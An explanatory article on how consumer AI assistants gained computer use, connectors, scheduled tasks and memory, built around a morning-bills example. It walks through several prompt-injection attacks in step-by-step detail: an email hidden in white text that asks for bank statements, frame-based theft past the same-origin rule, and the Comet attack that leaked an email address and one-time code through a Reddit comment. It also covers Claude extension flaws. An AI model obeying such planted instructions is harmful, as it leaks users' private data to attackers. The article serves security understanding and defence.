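# Agent-style features in consumer AI assistants: computer use, connectors, scheduled tasks and memory

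## How chat assistants came to act for their users

A consumer AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, consists of a language model, which is a program that produces text in response to text, and the software that a company builds around the model. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only write replies, and users had to act on them themselves. Since 2025, companies have been adding features that let assistants act too, for example by booking a flight they found or sending an email they wrote. Software that works this way is usually called an "agent". Four features account for most of the change: computer use, connectors, scheduled tasks and memory.

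In computer use, the assistant operates a browser or desktop through its ordinary interface, reading the screen or page, clicking and typing much as a person would. This is appealing because it works on websites and programs that nobody has adapted for AI.

A connector lets the assistant read or change data in another service, such as a mailbox or calendar, without using the screen. The companies also call it an app, or include it in a "plugin".

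Memory is information that the assistant stores in one conversation and uses in later ones, such as the name of the user's accountant or how the user likes emails worded.

A scheduled task is a stored instruction that the assistant runs later, once or repeatedly, without a new request. An event-triggered task is a stored instruction that runs when something happens in a connected service, such as the arrival of an email. Either kind can lead to an unattended run, during which the user is not watching and cannot promptly stop the assistant. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns users about this and advises them not to schedule tasks they find sensitive.

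### The morning-bills example

One small chore illustrates most of what follows. A user connects a mailbox and a calendar to an assistant and tells it to check the mail for bills every morning, enter the due dates in the calendar, and draft replies to any that need one.

Companies advertise their assistants for everyday chores. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill as its first example of everyday help. Google lists searching email, drafting replies and creating calendar events among the actions its Gemini Spark agent can take, and Spark can run a task at a fixed time each day. Such chores can involve all four features. The assistant needs connectors to reach the user's mailbox and calendar, and a scheduled task to check them every morning. It uses memory to keep notes on which companies the user really has accounts with,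 and computer use if a company posts its bills only on a website behind a login.

### From Operator to the always-on agent

OpenAI first launched its agent features separately. In January 2025 it released ChatGPT Tasks, which ran a stored request at a set time, and Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Operator could scroll, click and type but was poor at analysis. Deep research, the company's report-writing tool, could not interact with websites or reach pages that required a login. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced on 17 July 2025 that the company had combined Operator and deep research into one agent for paying users. The new agent had its own virtual computer (a simulated machine in a data centre) with two kinds of browser and a terminal for typed commands, and users could set a finished task to recur.

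Connectors were more restricted than the rest of that release. ChatGPT agent could use them to summarise an inbox or find a free slot in a calendar, but not to change anything there. For that, the user had to take over the agent's browser and log in to the site by hand.

Anthropic started with a coding agent, Claude Code, and then applied its abilities to everyday files on the user's own Mac in Claude Cowork. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the first version of Cowork to 12 January 2026, scheduled tasks to 25 February and computer use to 23 March. In July Anthropic also began running Cowork sessions on its own servers, so scheduled tasks could run with none of the user's devices online.

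Google launched Gemini Spark in May 2026. Spark can browse in the user's own Chrome, with access to every site where the user is signed in, or in a remote browser. The remote browser keeps running after the user closes the laptop, but it stops when a site requires a login.

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI combined most of its agent features into one product, ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as able to stay with a project for hours. It includes plugins, computer use on the desktop, and scheduled tasks that can start at a set time or when an event occurs. The same post announced that OpenAI would retire Atlas, the web browser with ChatGPT built in that it had launched the previous October. Atlas's functions moved into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, so users no longer needed a special browser to get an agent that browses.

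In the autumn, companies introduced agents that run continuously and contact users unprompted. Meta announced Muse on 8 September (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Meta says it runs on a dedicated cloud computer with its own browser (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). On 29 September OpenAI announced "dots", which each have a cloud computer and keep working between conversations, and on 2 December it extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan. On 21 October Anthropic opened a waitlist for Claude Duet, an app that sends a short brief each morning on what matters across the user's connected apps, then watches those apps through the day (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). Microsoft has so far focused on office users. It introduced an Autopilot feature for Copilot on 17 November (Spataro, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, 2026), but Office Watch notes that the headline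 features require an early-access programme, an extra licence, or both (*Microsoft Ignite 2026*, 2026).

Free users get some of these features but not others. OpenAI includes ChatGPT Work in its desktop app on every plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) also list connectors for iCloud mail and calendar, available on all plans since 27 October, and links to financial accounts for free users in the United States. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) reports that the Free plan and the cheap Go plan don't include Dots, and that OpenAI has no timetable for offering them to free users. Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users on 2 March 2026, but it announced computer use in Cowork, and later Duet, for its paying Pro and Max subscribers. Google's instructions from August 2026 required a Google AI Ultra subscription for Spark. Unlike the other always-on agents, Muse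 is free for most people, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use.

In theory, someone with a free ChatGPT account, the desktop app and an iCloud address seems able to set up most of the morning-bills routine already. OpenAI says the iCloud connector can find emails and update calendar events, but does not mention drafting replies.

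### One turn of the agent loop

All these products run on the same cycle, the agent loop. The model reads its context (everything it receives as input at that step), chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Information from one step carries over to the next only if the software includes it in the context again.

Suppose the bills task starts at seven in the morning. The software around the model first assembles the context from the company's standing instructions, the date, any relevant memories, the user's stored request, and a list of the available tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and the inputs it needs. A tool for searching mail might need a search phrase and a range of dates.

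The model can only produce text, so to act, it then writes a tool call, which is a short structured message in a format that the company has trained it to use. The message names a tool and fills in the inputs. Here, the tool is mail search, and the inputs are the words "invoice" or "amount due" and a start time of yesterday morning. The mailbox has not been searched yet.

Ordinary software receives the call and checks that the tool exists and that the inputs have the right form. It may also check whether the user's settings allow the action or require approval first. If the checks pass, it sends the request to the mail service with an access token, a digital pass that the user granted when setting up the connector. The model does not need to handle the token, and in Duet, Anthropic keeps passwords and sign-in tokens out of the model's direct view.

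The mail service returns three messages. The software converts them to text, adds them to the context and runs the model again on all of it. The model finds an electricity bill due on 14 December and writes a second tool call to create a calendar entry. The software executes the call, adds a line confirming success and runs the model once more. This repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call, in this case a summary that the user reads at breakfast.

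Computer use follows the same cycle with different tools. The assistant sends clicks and keystrokes and receives a picture of the screen or the text of the page.

The model can affect the world only through the software that connects it to its tools. It can generate any request, but the software won't carry out one for a tool that is missing from the list or that the settings forbid. This makes the software the natural place to enforce hard limits. The weak point is when tool results return to the model, because they bring text written by other people into its context.

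### Read tools and write tools

A read tool only brings information in, while a write tool changes something or sends something out. In the bills routine, the assistant reads when it searches the mailbox and looks at the calendar, and writes when it adds a due date and saves a draft.

Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 shows why the difference between read and write access matters. Until July 2026 it could only search and read. On 7 July, Anthropic added write tools that let Claude draft, send and organise email, manage calendar events, change mailbox settings, and create or update files. Access to Microsoft's chat service, Teams, stayed read-only. The write tools require two administrator permissions, one on the Microsoft side and one in the organisation's Claude settings.

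Some write actions are easier to undo than others. A user can delete a wrong calendar entry, and a bad draft stays in a folder until someone looks at it, but a sent email can't be taken back. The bills routine asks only for drafts, but its connector may well be able to send email too, since a product may offer both together. An assistant can easily have more power than its task needs.

A tool that only seems to read web pages can also send information out. To load a page, the assistant has to send its address to whoever runs the site, and an address can contain any text, including a bank balance. This is one reason ChatGPT asks the user to approve certain links before opening them, a safeguard that OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) mentions among its protections.

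### Prompt injection

One of the three emails that enter the context comes from a stranger. It looks like an invoice, but further down it contains an instruction in white text on a white background. The instruction is for any AI assistant processing the message to find the user's latest bank statement and forward it to an address for "payment verification". The user would never see this text, but the model reads it along with everything else in the context.

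This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, document, image or email that the assistant reads, and the assistant may follow them as if they came from the user. OpenAI attributes the problem to the fact that a conversation today may include content from many sources, any of which could be written to steer the model, whereas early chatbots dealt with one user. It gives an example similar to the bills routine, in which a user asks an agent to answer the overnight email and an attacker's message leads it to look for bank statements and share them.

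The difficulty is that the model receives the user's request and the stranger's sentence as text in the same context. Companies label which text came from the user and which came from a tool, and they train models to give the user's words priority. But the labels are themselves input that the model has to interpret, and training it to respect them doesn't guarantee that it always will. Databases once had a similar weakness, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Nobody has built an equivalent separation inside a language model, whose usefulness depends on reading a document and responding to what it means.

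OpenAI compares prompt injection to phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to trick people into giving up passwords. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because an attacker can try a thousand wordings on a copy of the same assistant before sending one to a victim, and a wording that works on one user's assistant has a good chance of working on another's.

The user's phrasing makes some difference. OpenAI advises against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they leave more room for a planted instruction to pass as part of the task. The bills instruction is narrower, but it still has the assistant read mail from anyone who knows the user's address, and a fake bill is the kind of message it is looking for.

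The damage a prompt injection can do depends on the assistant's tools. If the assistant can only answer questions, a successful attack produces a bad answer. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it acknowledged that attacks could now do more damage because the agent could take direct actions with the user's data and on sites where the user had logged in.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this situation, the confused deputy, long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that translates other programs into runnable form) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write to a protected system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging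 output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The assistant in the bills routine could easily become one, because it can open the user's mailbox and the stranger who wrote the fake invoice cannot. If the trick works, the mail service receives a valid request from a program the user authorised, without the attacker stealing a password or breaking any software.

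Hardy proposed fixing the compiler by requiring whoever names a file to also hand over permission to write to it. The compiler would then use the user's authority for the user's file and its own for the statistics. Under the same rule, a request to an assistant that began in a stranger's email would carry no authority, because the stranger has none. The rule is hard to apply to an assistant because the model writes its tool call after reading the whole context at once, and the call carries no reliable record of whose sentence prompted it.

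## Computer use: operating a browser or a desktop

Suppose the electricity company in the morning-bills routine stops emailing its bills and posts them on its website, behind a login. Nobody has built a connector for the site, so the assistant has to open it and click through to the bill, as the customer would.

### The screen-and-action cycle

Computer use is an agent loop that uses screenshots. The software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context, along with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model works out what the screen shows, decides which item to use and finds its position. It then writes a tool call to click there, giving the position in pixels from the left and top edges. The software passes the click to the browser or operating system in the same form as a mouse click. It waits a moment for the page to change, takes another screenshot and runs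 the model again. Typing and scrolling follow the same pattern.

Unlike a request to a calendar connector, a click returns no confirmation or error message, so the model has only the next screenshot to show whether it worked. If the page looks unchanged, the model has to infer whether the site is slow, the click missed or the button does nothing. The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. For example, a cookie notice may appear, so that a click meant for "My bills" lands on "Accept all".

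Models have become much better at finding the right place to click. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the model it released in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, up from 76.9% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measures whether a model can locate a named item in a screenshot. Astra still missed about one item in fourteen, but the test uses crowded professional software, and most web pages are easier.

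### Reading pixels or reading structure

A browser also holds a web page as a tree of elements, such as headings, links and password boxes, many of them labeled. Operating systems keep a similar tree for desktop programs, called the accessibility tree, so that screen readers can describe a window to blind users. The software around a model can give it this structure as text, either instead of a picture or together with one. The model then writes something like "click element 17", and the software finds the element. This way, the model doesn't have to work out coordinates or read details such as the amount on a bill from an image.

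Reading the underlying structure works badly when a site's programmers left out the labels, or when a program draws its whole window as one image, as many maps and games do. A screenshot works on anything a person can see. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official ranking for a test described below, has a separate list for models that work without the accessibility tree.

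The two methods also expose different information. A password box shows dots on the screen, but the page's structure can contain the password itself. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examined seven browsers with AI assistants, and the risks it lists include the ability to read masked input such as passwords.

A page's structure can also include text that visitors don't see, such as white text on a white background or a comment in the code. Screenshots can contain hidden instructions too, even though they show only what is on the screen. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) described instructions hidden in the image itself, in text that a person would overlook but the model could read. Brave, which makes its own browser, found the problem in a competitor, Comet, the AI browser from the search company Perplexity.

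### Why the screen comes last

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* sets out Claude's order of preference among tools. Claude uses a connector if there is one. If not, it may work in a browser, either the one built into the Claude desktop app or the user's own Chrome. It clicks and types on the desktop only if neither of those will work. Anthropic gives the example of Slack, the workplace chat service, where fetching messages through the connector takes seconds, while using the Slack window takes much longer and goes wrong more often.

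To add an electricity bill to a calendar through a connector, the model writes one tool call with the title and date. On the screen, it has to open the calendar, move to the right month, click the day, type the title, set a reminder and save, with a new screenshot and another run of the model each time. Small error rates add up over many steps. An assistant that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes will finish a 50-step task correctly only about 60% of the time. Real assistants do correct some of their mistakes, which improves the odds but takes more steps.

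The order helps with safety too. A mail connector can reach only mail, while a mouse can reach whatever is on the screen.

### How capable the assistants are

The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld, which gives an agent tasks to do on a working desktop. The current version of the original test, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 tasks involving browsers, files and office programs. gentic.news' *Claude Computer Use Preview* gives a human baseline of 72.4% and a score of 31.3% for Anthropic's first computer-use model, from October 2024. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 78.7% and Claude Fable 5 had scored 85.0%, according to the companies' own reports, collected by R&D World (2026). In August, the top agent on the official leaderboard reached 90.2%, according to Yutori.

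The leading agents have passed the human baseline on short chores, at least under generous test conditions. Steel.dev, a site that tracks such results, reports that Fable 5 could take up to 100 steps per task and ran at maximum effort, the setting at which it reasons longest. An ordinary chore on a consumer plan may well get fewer steps or less reasoning. Steel.dev also notes that Anthropic had revised its test software before measuring an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, so that score is hard to compare with older ones.

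OSWorld 2.0 is a separate and much harder test. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to the research group Epoch AI. Graders divide each task into weighted checkpoints, so an agent can earn a partial score for a task it doesn't finish. The table gives partial scores that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic's figures are taken from the website Tabbit, which reproduces them.

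| Model | Partial score | Published by | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | Anthropic | modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | Anthropic | modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | OpenAI | offline tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | OpenAI | offline tasks, official settings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | OpenAI | offline tasks |

Claude Opus 5 appears twice in the table, with results five points apart. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra is about the same size, so the table isn't enough to tell which of them is better at using a computer.

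Partial scores also make the agents look more reliable than they are. An assistant might log in to the electricity site, find the right bill and read the amount correctly, but enter the due date in the wrong month. It might pass three checkpoints out of four, and the user would still pay late. When every checkpoint has to pass, Fable 5.1's score drops to 41.7%, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026). The leading model therefore left at least one thing undone or wrong on most of these long tasks.

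OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's time is less than half what a skilled person needs, but someone still has to check which tasks went wrong.

Newer models came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists better computer use among the improvements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, up from 17.9% for the version before it. The index consists of real jobs of the kind a client might give a freelancer. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Both tests cover whole jobs in which operating a screen is at most one part. They are probably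 a better measure than OSWorld-Verified of whether an assistant can do a piece of work for someone. On both, the best models still fail about half the time.

Capability scores omit much of what matters to someone giving an agent access to a real account. OpenAI's OSWorld 2.0 results come from tasks that work offline, so the agent never has to handle a live website with a login page and a cookie notice. A test desktop holds no real money or private mail, so an agent's mistakes there harm nobody. Checkpoints can catch a side effect, such as a deleted file, only if the test's designers thought to check for it. OSWorld also measures whether an agent can do a task when no stranger is trying to redirect it to a different one. The harm a mistake or an attack can do depends a good deal on where the assistant is working.

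### A remote browser

A remote browser, such as Gemini Spark's, runs on the company's servers and starts with no access to the user's files, open tabs or accounts. This option protects the user's computer better than running the assistant anywhere else, because any malicious file the assistant downloads lands on a machine in a data centre.

A browser with no saved logins can't open the user's electricity bill, so at the login page the user has to take over from Spark and sign in by hand. The site then leaves a cookie, a small piece of data that lets it recognise the user without asking for the password again. Google keeps these cookies between sessions for convenience, so a remote browser that began with no accounts can gain access to several over the weeks, perhaps the electricity company first, then a shop and an airline. Each login makes the assistant more useful but also increases the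 number of accounts a successful attacker could reach.

Users can delete all saved browser data in Spark's settings, and turning Spark off also deletes it. Google sometimes deletes this data itself, after which users may have to sign in again. Google separately stores files and data left over from code that Spark ran on its remote computer, so users who want a clean start must also delete these, using a different button.

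### The user's own browser

Spark can also work in the user's own Chrome, as can Claude and ChatGPT through their extensions. The electricity site then opens without a new login because the user logged in last week, and the same is true of every other site where the user is signed in. If the user permits it, Spark can sign in to more sites with passwords saved in Chrome's password manager. To a website, the assistant's clicks look much like the user's own. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, relays a warning from the security firm Zenity Labs that Claude's extension stays logged in and acts under the user's identity.

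The browser still separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so the assistant doesn't automatically get access to the user's files. The user's accounts are much less separated from each other, because their logins are all in the same browser, although Google says it restricts Spark to websites relevant to the task. Those logins existed before the task and remain after it, and turning Spark off does not erase Chrome's browsing data.

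Spark may continue a task in the remote browser if the user shuts the laptop halfway through or presses the stop button in Chrome's side panel. That button ends only the browsing, and Gemini then tries to continue another way. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a different stop button, in Spark's own text box. Someone who has just seen the assistant do something alarming could easily press the wrong one.

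### The whole desktop

On the desktop, Claude and ChatGPT can operate ordinary programs, which gives them the widest reach of the three. Claude asks before using each application, but its screenshots can include anything visible, such as a medical letter or a message from a friend who hasn't agreed to share it. Anthropic advises users to close sensitive files first.

On recent versions of macOS, Claude can work in background windows while the user does something else, and it generally waits if the user is typing. This is more convenient than watching the pointer move on its own, but it also makes it easier to miss what the assistant is doing. ChatGPT's Computer Use also runs in the background, and users can include it in a scheduled task.

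Anthropic tells users that computer use has no sandbox between Claude and their applications. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network connections a piece of software can reach. A company can sandbox code that the assistant writes, because that code can often work on copies of a few files. Sandboxing computer use would defeat its purpose, because the user wants Claude to work in their real calendar. The calendar program runs with all the access the user has given it, so when Claude clicks "Delete" on an event, the program deletes the real event.

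An assistant with permission to use one application can also trigger actions in another. In Anthropic's example, Claude is allowed to use a mail program but not Chrome. If Claude clicks a link in an email, the page may still open in Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening, and opening a link can be enough to send private data out.

The assistant works on the user's own machine, so there is no session to clear afterwards, and any setting it changes stays changed until someone notices and changes it back. Anthropic recommends keeping computer use away from banking, healthcare and government applications, and strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts. This advice rules out having Claude pay the electricity company through a banking app as part of the bills routine.

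### The same-origin rule

People can safely keep a bank open in one browser tab and an unknown website in the next because of a rule called the same-origin policy. An origin is, roughly, a website's address. The browser prevents code from one origin from reading or changing another origin's content, including its cookies. Even if the unknown website embeds the bank's page in a frame, so that the visitor sees both at once, the outer page can't read what is in the frame.

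The rule restricts the code in web pages, but an assistant in the browser isn't part of any page. In many designs it reads the screen as the user does, so it can see both the bank and the unknown website, and it can type what it reads on one into a form on the other. If the unknown website contains a prompt injection and the model follows it, the site gets bank data it could never have read by itself, even though the browser has enforced its rule correctly. As Roesner and Kohlbrenner put it, the protection has become only as strong as the assistant's resistance to prompt injection. This is the confused deputy problem again, since the site tricks the assistant into using access that comes from the browser's logins.

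Their test, in January and February 2026, used a web page containing a frame from a second website. The user asks the assistant to summarise the page. The page also contains planted instructions to include the frame's contents in the summary and enter it in a form, which automatically sends it to the attacker. They demonstrated the theft on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. They also found the preconditions for it in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, assuming a prompt injection succeeds.

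The attack works only if the sensitive site allows other sites to embed it and has loose cookie settings, and a careful bank would avoid both. But it can also run in the opposite direction, with a malicious advertisement in a frame stealing from the legitimate page around it. OpenAI declined the researchers' report, saying they hadn't shown an end-to-end prompt injection attack. The company has since begun retiring Atlas, so the result doesn't directly apply to the ChatGPT app and extension that replaced it.

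The assistants in Brave, Microsoft Edge and Firefox did better on security because they could do less. The most restrictive designs give the model only limited information about a page, in a fixed format, which is enough to summarise an article but of little use for fetching a bill. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), repeated his expectation that agentic browser extensions are "fatally flawed" and that nobody can build them safely. The 2026 comparison supports a weaker version of his claim, that safer designs exist but have so far lacked much of what makes an agent useful.

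### Two documented cases

The first well-known demonstration targeted Comet, and Chaikin and Sahib published Brave's account of it, *Agentic Browser Security*, in August 2025. They planted instructions in a Reddit comment and hid them behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. A user opened the page and pressed the button to summarise it, then did nothing further. Comet's assistant read the hidden comment along with the rest of the page and followed the instructions. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then started a login with that address, which made Perplexity email a one-time code, and read the code in Gmail, where the user was already signed in. Finally, it posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could collect them and take over the account.

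That last step is exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it. The attacker only needed to be able to post a comment on someone else's website.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. Brave tested again the next day and found the fix incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave published its findings a week later, then found in further tests that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Brave was developing a competing assistant at the time and had an interest in the comparison, but its account is specific about the steps and dates. In October it reported the hidden text in screenshots, which showed that the earlier fixes had not removed the underlying weakness to prompt injection.

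The second case was a flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension that could be exploited without fooling the model. The extension has nine built-in tasks, including reading Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar, and a click on the claude.ai website starts them. The security firm Manifold Security found that the extension never checked whether a person had made the click, even though browsers mark clicks that come from a program. Another extension that could run code on claude.ai could therefore fake a click with six lines of code, and Claude would begin the task as if the user had asked for it.

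By default, Claude asks before acting, so the user would see an approval box for a task they hadn't requested. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that in "Act without asking" mode, Claude would read the mail silently. TechRadar reports that Manifold rated the severity 7.7 on the standard ten-point scale with approvals on and 9.6 with them off.

Anthropic had already restricted other extensions to the fixed set of tasks in May 2026, after an earlier flaw let them send Claude any request (The Hacker News, 2026). Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* reports the researchers' objection that this change limited the requests but not which extensions could send them. Manifold reported the missing check in May and confirmed on 7 July that the attack still worked in version 1.0.80, the latest at the time.

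An attacker would first have had to get a malicious extension onto the user's computer, which makes this harder to carry out than an attack through a Reddit comment. Anthropic has patched another flaw that only required the user to visit a malicious website. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that researchers at the security firm Koi showed such a site could send instructions to Claude's extension without a click. The extension had more than three million users, and an attacker could have used the flaw to read their Google Drive files and steal the tokens that give access to Gmail.

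## Connectors: reaching into mail, files and other accounts

A connector reaches one service, whereas an assistant in the user's own browser can reach every account the user is signed in to. The user approves a list of permissions before the connector can do anything. Suppose the user in the morning-bills routine keeps their mail at Outlook.com and wants Claude to check it through Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector.

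### Access without a password

Sharing the password, the simplest way to let a program into a mailbox, gives it access to the whole account, including the page for changing the password. The owner can revoke that access only by choosing a new password. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that Bank of America has warned customers against sharing their banking passwords with AI assistants.

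Connectors generally use a standard called OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines it as a way for an outside application to get limited access to a service with the account owner's approval.

The user clicks "Connect" in Claude, which sends their browser to Microsoft's sign-in page. They type their password there, so Anthropic never receives it. Microsoft then lists the scopes Claude is requesting, which are named kinds of access such as Mail.Read for reading mail or Mail.Send for sending it. If the user agrees, Microsoft sends the browser back with a one-time code, which Anthropic's servers exchange for tokens.

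A connection usually uses two tokens. The access token accompanies each request and soon expires, typically after 60 to 90 minutes for a work account. The refresh token lets Anthropic's servers get a new access token without asking the user again. For work accounts, Anthropic says the refresh token expires by default after 90 days without use. A task that runs every morning uses it often enough to keep it active, so the connection can last until somebody revokes it.

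For a personal account, the connector requests twelve permissions covering mail, calendar, files, contacts and mailbox settings, besides the two for signing in. The bills routine needs only a few of these, and none of the file permissions. Some permissions also allow more than any one chore needs. Mail.ReadWrite, which lets Claude save a draft, also lets it move messages to Deleted Items. A user who wants Claude only to save drafts therefore needs the assistant's own software to set a narrower limit.

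*Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) says the permissions for the work version look "terribly extensive" at first glance. Anthropic answers that they are delegated permissions, which means Claude can open only what the signed-in user could already open. In a company, this keeps one employee's assistant out of a colleague's private mail. It protects someone with a personal account much less, because that person can already open everything in the account.

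Users can end the connection in Claude's settings and can also remove the permission in their Microsoft account. Google users can review a similar list of linked apps. Revoking access stops new requests, but emails Claude has already retrieved stay in the user's stored chats.

### The Model Context Protocol

OAuth gives the assistant access to the account. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to describe what the assistant can do there. Anthropic introduced this open standard in November 2024 so that developers could write one connector for many assistants. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the MCP software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems make many of these downloads, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users.

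A Model Context Protocol (MCP) connector is a server, a program that responds to requests. The software around the model requests a list of the server's tools and adds it to the model's context. The MCP specification calls this design "model-controlled" because the model decides which tool to use.

The announcement of the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives the example of a call to a tool named "search" with the single input "otters". The server would run the search and return the result, usually as text. If a call fails because a date is in the wrong format, the error message also goes to the model so it can correct the date and try again.

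A server can also ask for user input first, such as a confirmation. The assistant's software then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, says this will let its tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

The July version also tightened sign-in. An assistant connected to several services could in some circumstances send one service's sign-in code to another. The assistant's software must now check who issued a code before using it, and it may not reuse one issuer's credentials with another. These rules protect the tokens but don't affect what the model reads or what it writes into a tool call.

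### Who sees the data

When the bills task searches for "amount due", Anthropic's servers pass the search to Microsoft, which sees the search terms and sends the matching emails back through the same servers. The connector doesn't keep its own copy of the user's files, but the results remain in the chat. If the user shares that chat, other people don't see the raw results, but they do see Claude's answer, which may repeat much of them.

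Once the connection exists, these requests don't involve the user's computer. In Anthropic's tests, Microsoft treated them as coming from Anthropic's network, wherever the user was. An employer that allows sign-ins only from its own network therefore blocks the connector for all its staff. If the employer instead requires an approved device, Microsoft checks the device the employee used to connect, which may not be the one they are using now.

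Some connectors send data through an additional company. Anthropic hosts the Microsoft 365 connector itself, but anyone can run an MCP server, and whoever runs it receives everything the model writes in its tool calls. When Gemini Spark reads Gmail, the data initially stays within Google, but Google warns that Spark can share information from connected apps with the websites it visits.

### What connectors can do beyond search

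For work accounts, Anthropic now lists seven read tools and 35 write tools in the Microsoft 365 connector. Claude can forward an email, delete a calendar event, replace the contents of a file or set an out-of-office reply. Since September 2026 it has also been able to send Teams messages, which the first set of write tools did not allow.

One of the more consequential tools creates inbox rules. Outlook applies these rules to new mail automatically, so a bad rule keeps affecting mail after the conversation ends. Anthropic does not offer this tool for personal accounts, nor the tools for Teams and automatic replies. Personal users get the other write tools as soon as they connect, without needing an administrator to enable them. Claude asks before sending an email unless the user has chosen a setting that skips this confirmation.

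Anthropic has added limits that apply whatever the user chooses. It caps the number of messages and recipients, and it adds a header to Claude's emails identifying them as sent by an agent. No write tool accepts attachments, which makes it harder to steal a scanned passport by email, though Claude could still copy a document's text into a message. Deleted files go to the recycle bin, where the user can recover them.

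Google gives Spark a similar range of actions. It can forward emails, reschedule or cancel meetings, and rename or delete files in Drive. Users have to review its edits to shared documents before it makes them. After Spark acts in one of these services, its confirmation includes a link to the service so the user can undo the change. This helps with a cancelled meeting, but not with an email that someone has already read.

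Shopping and travel services have connectors too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Turns Claude Into a Front Door for Daily Apps* lists Uber, Instacart and Booking.com among the more than 200 connectors in Claude's directory. Claude can suggest a suitable service during a conversation without the user looking for one. If it fills a grocery basket through Instacart, the basket appears in the user's Instacart account. Anthropic says Claude checks with the user before it completes a booking or purchase.

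The companies have been more cautious with bank accounts. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced bank links in May for Pro subscribers in the United States, and OpenAI extended them to Plus in June. Anthropic launched its own version on 5 November for paying users in the United States. Both use Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, and neither lets the assistant move money. Bank links would suit the bills routine quite well, because the assistant could check whether the user had ever paid the company named on a suspicious invoice.

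Read-only access stops an assistant from moving money but still exposes the user's financial records. ChatGPT can access balances, transactions, investments and debts, though not full account numbers. Claude can read up to two years of transactions, according to Keverenge, and two years of card payments can reveal a person's doctor, church and weekly routine. Anthropic says it won't train models on conversations in its finance hub, while OpenAI applies the user's general ChatGPT training setting. After a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but details already in the user's conversations stay until the user deletes them.

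### Hostile mail in a trusted mailbox

A valid token shows that the user gave Claude access to the mailbox, but not who wrote the messages in it. Anyone who knows the address can send one, even though the mailbox's contents are private. To a lesser extent, outsiders can also add content through calendar invitations, shared documents and comments on a team's files.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a prompt injection can succeed only if Claude can read content from outside the sources the user trusts and can take an action that could harm the user. A mail connector with write tools meets both conditions by itself, since it lets Claude read a stranger's email and send a reply.

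Removing the write tools doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The best-documented attack on a connector used an assistant that could only search, read and open web pages.

### ShadowLeak

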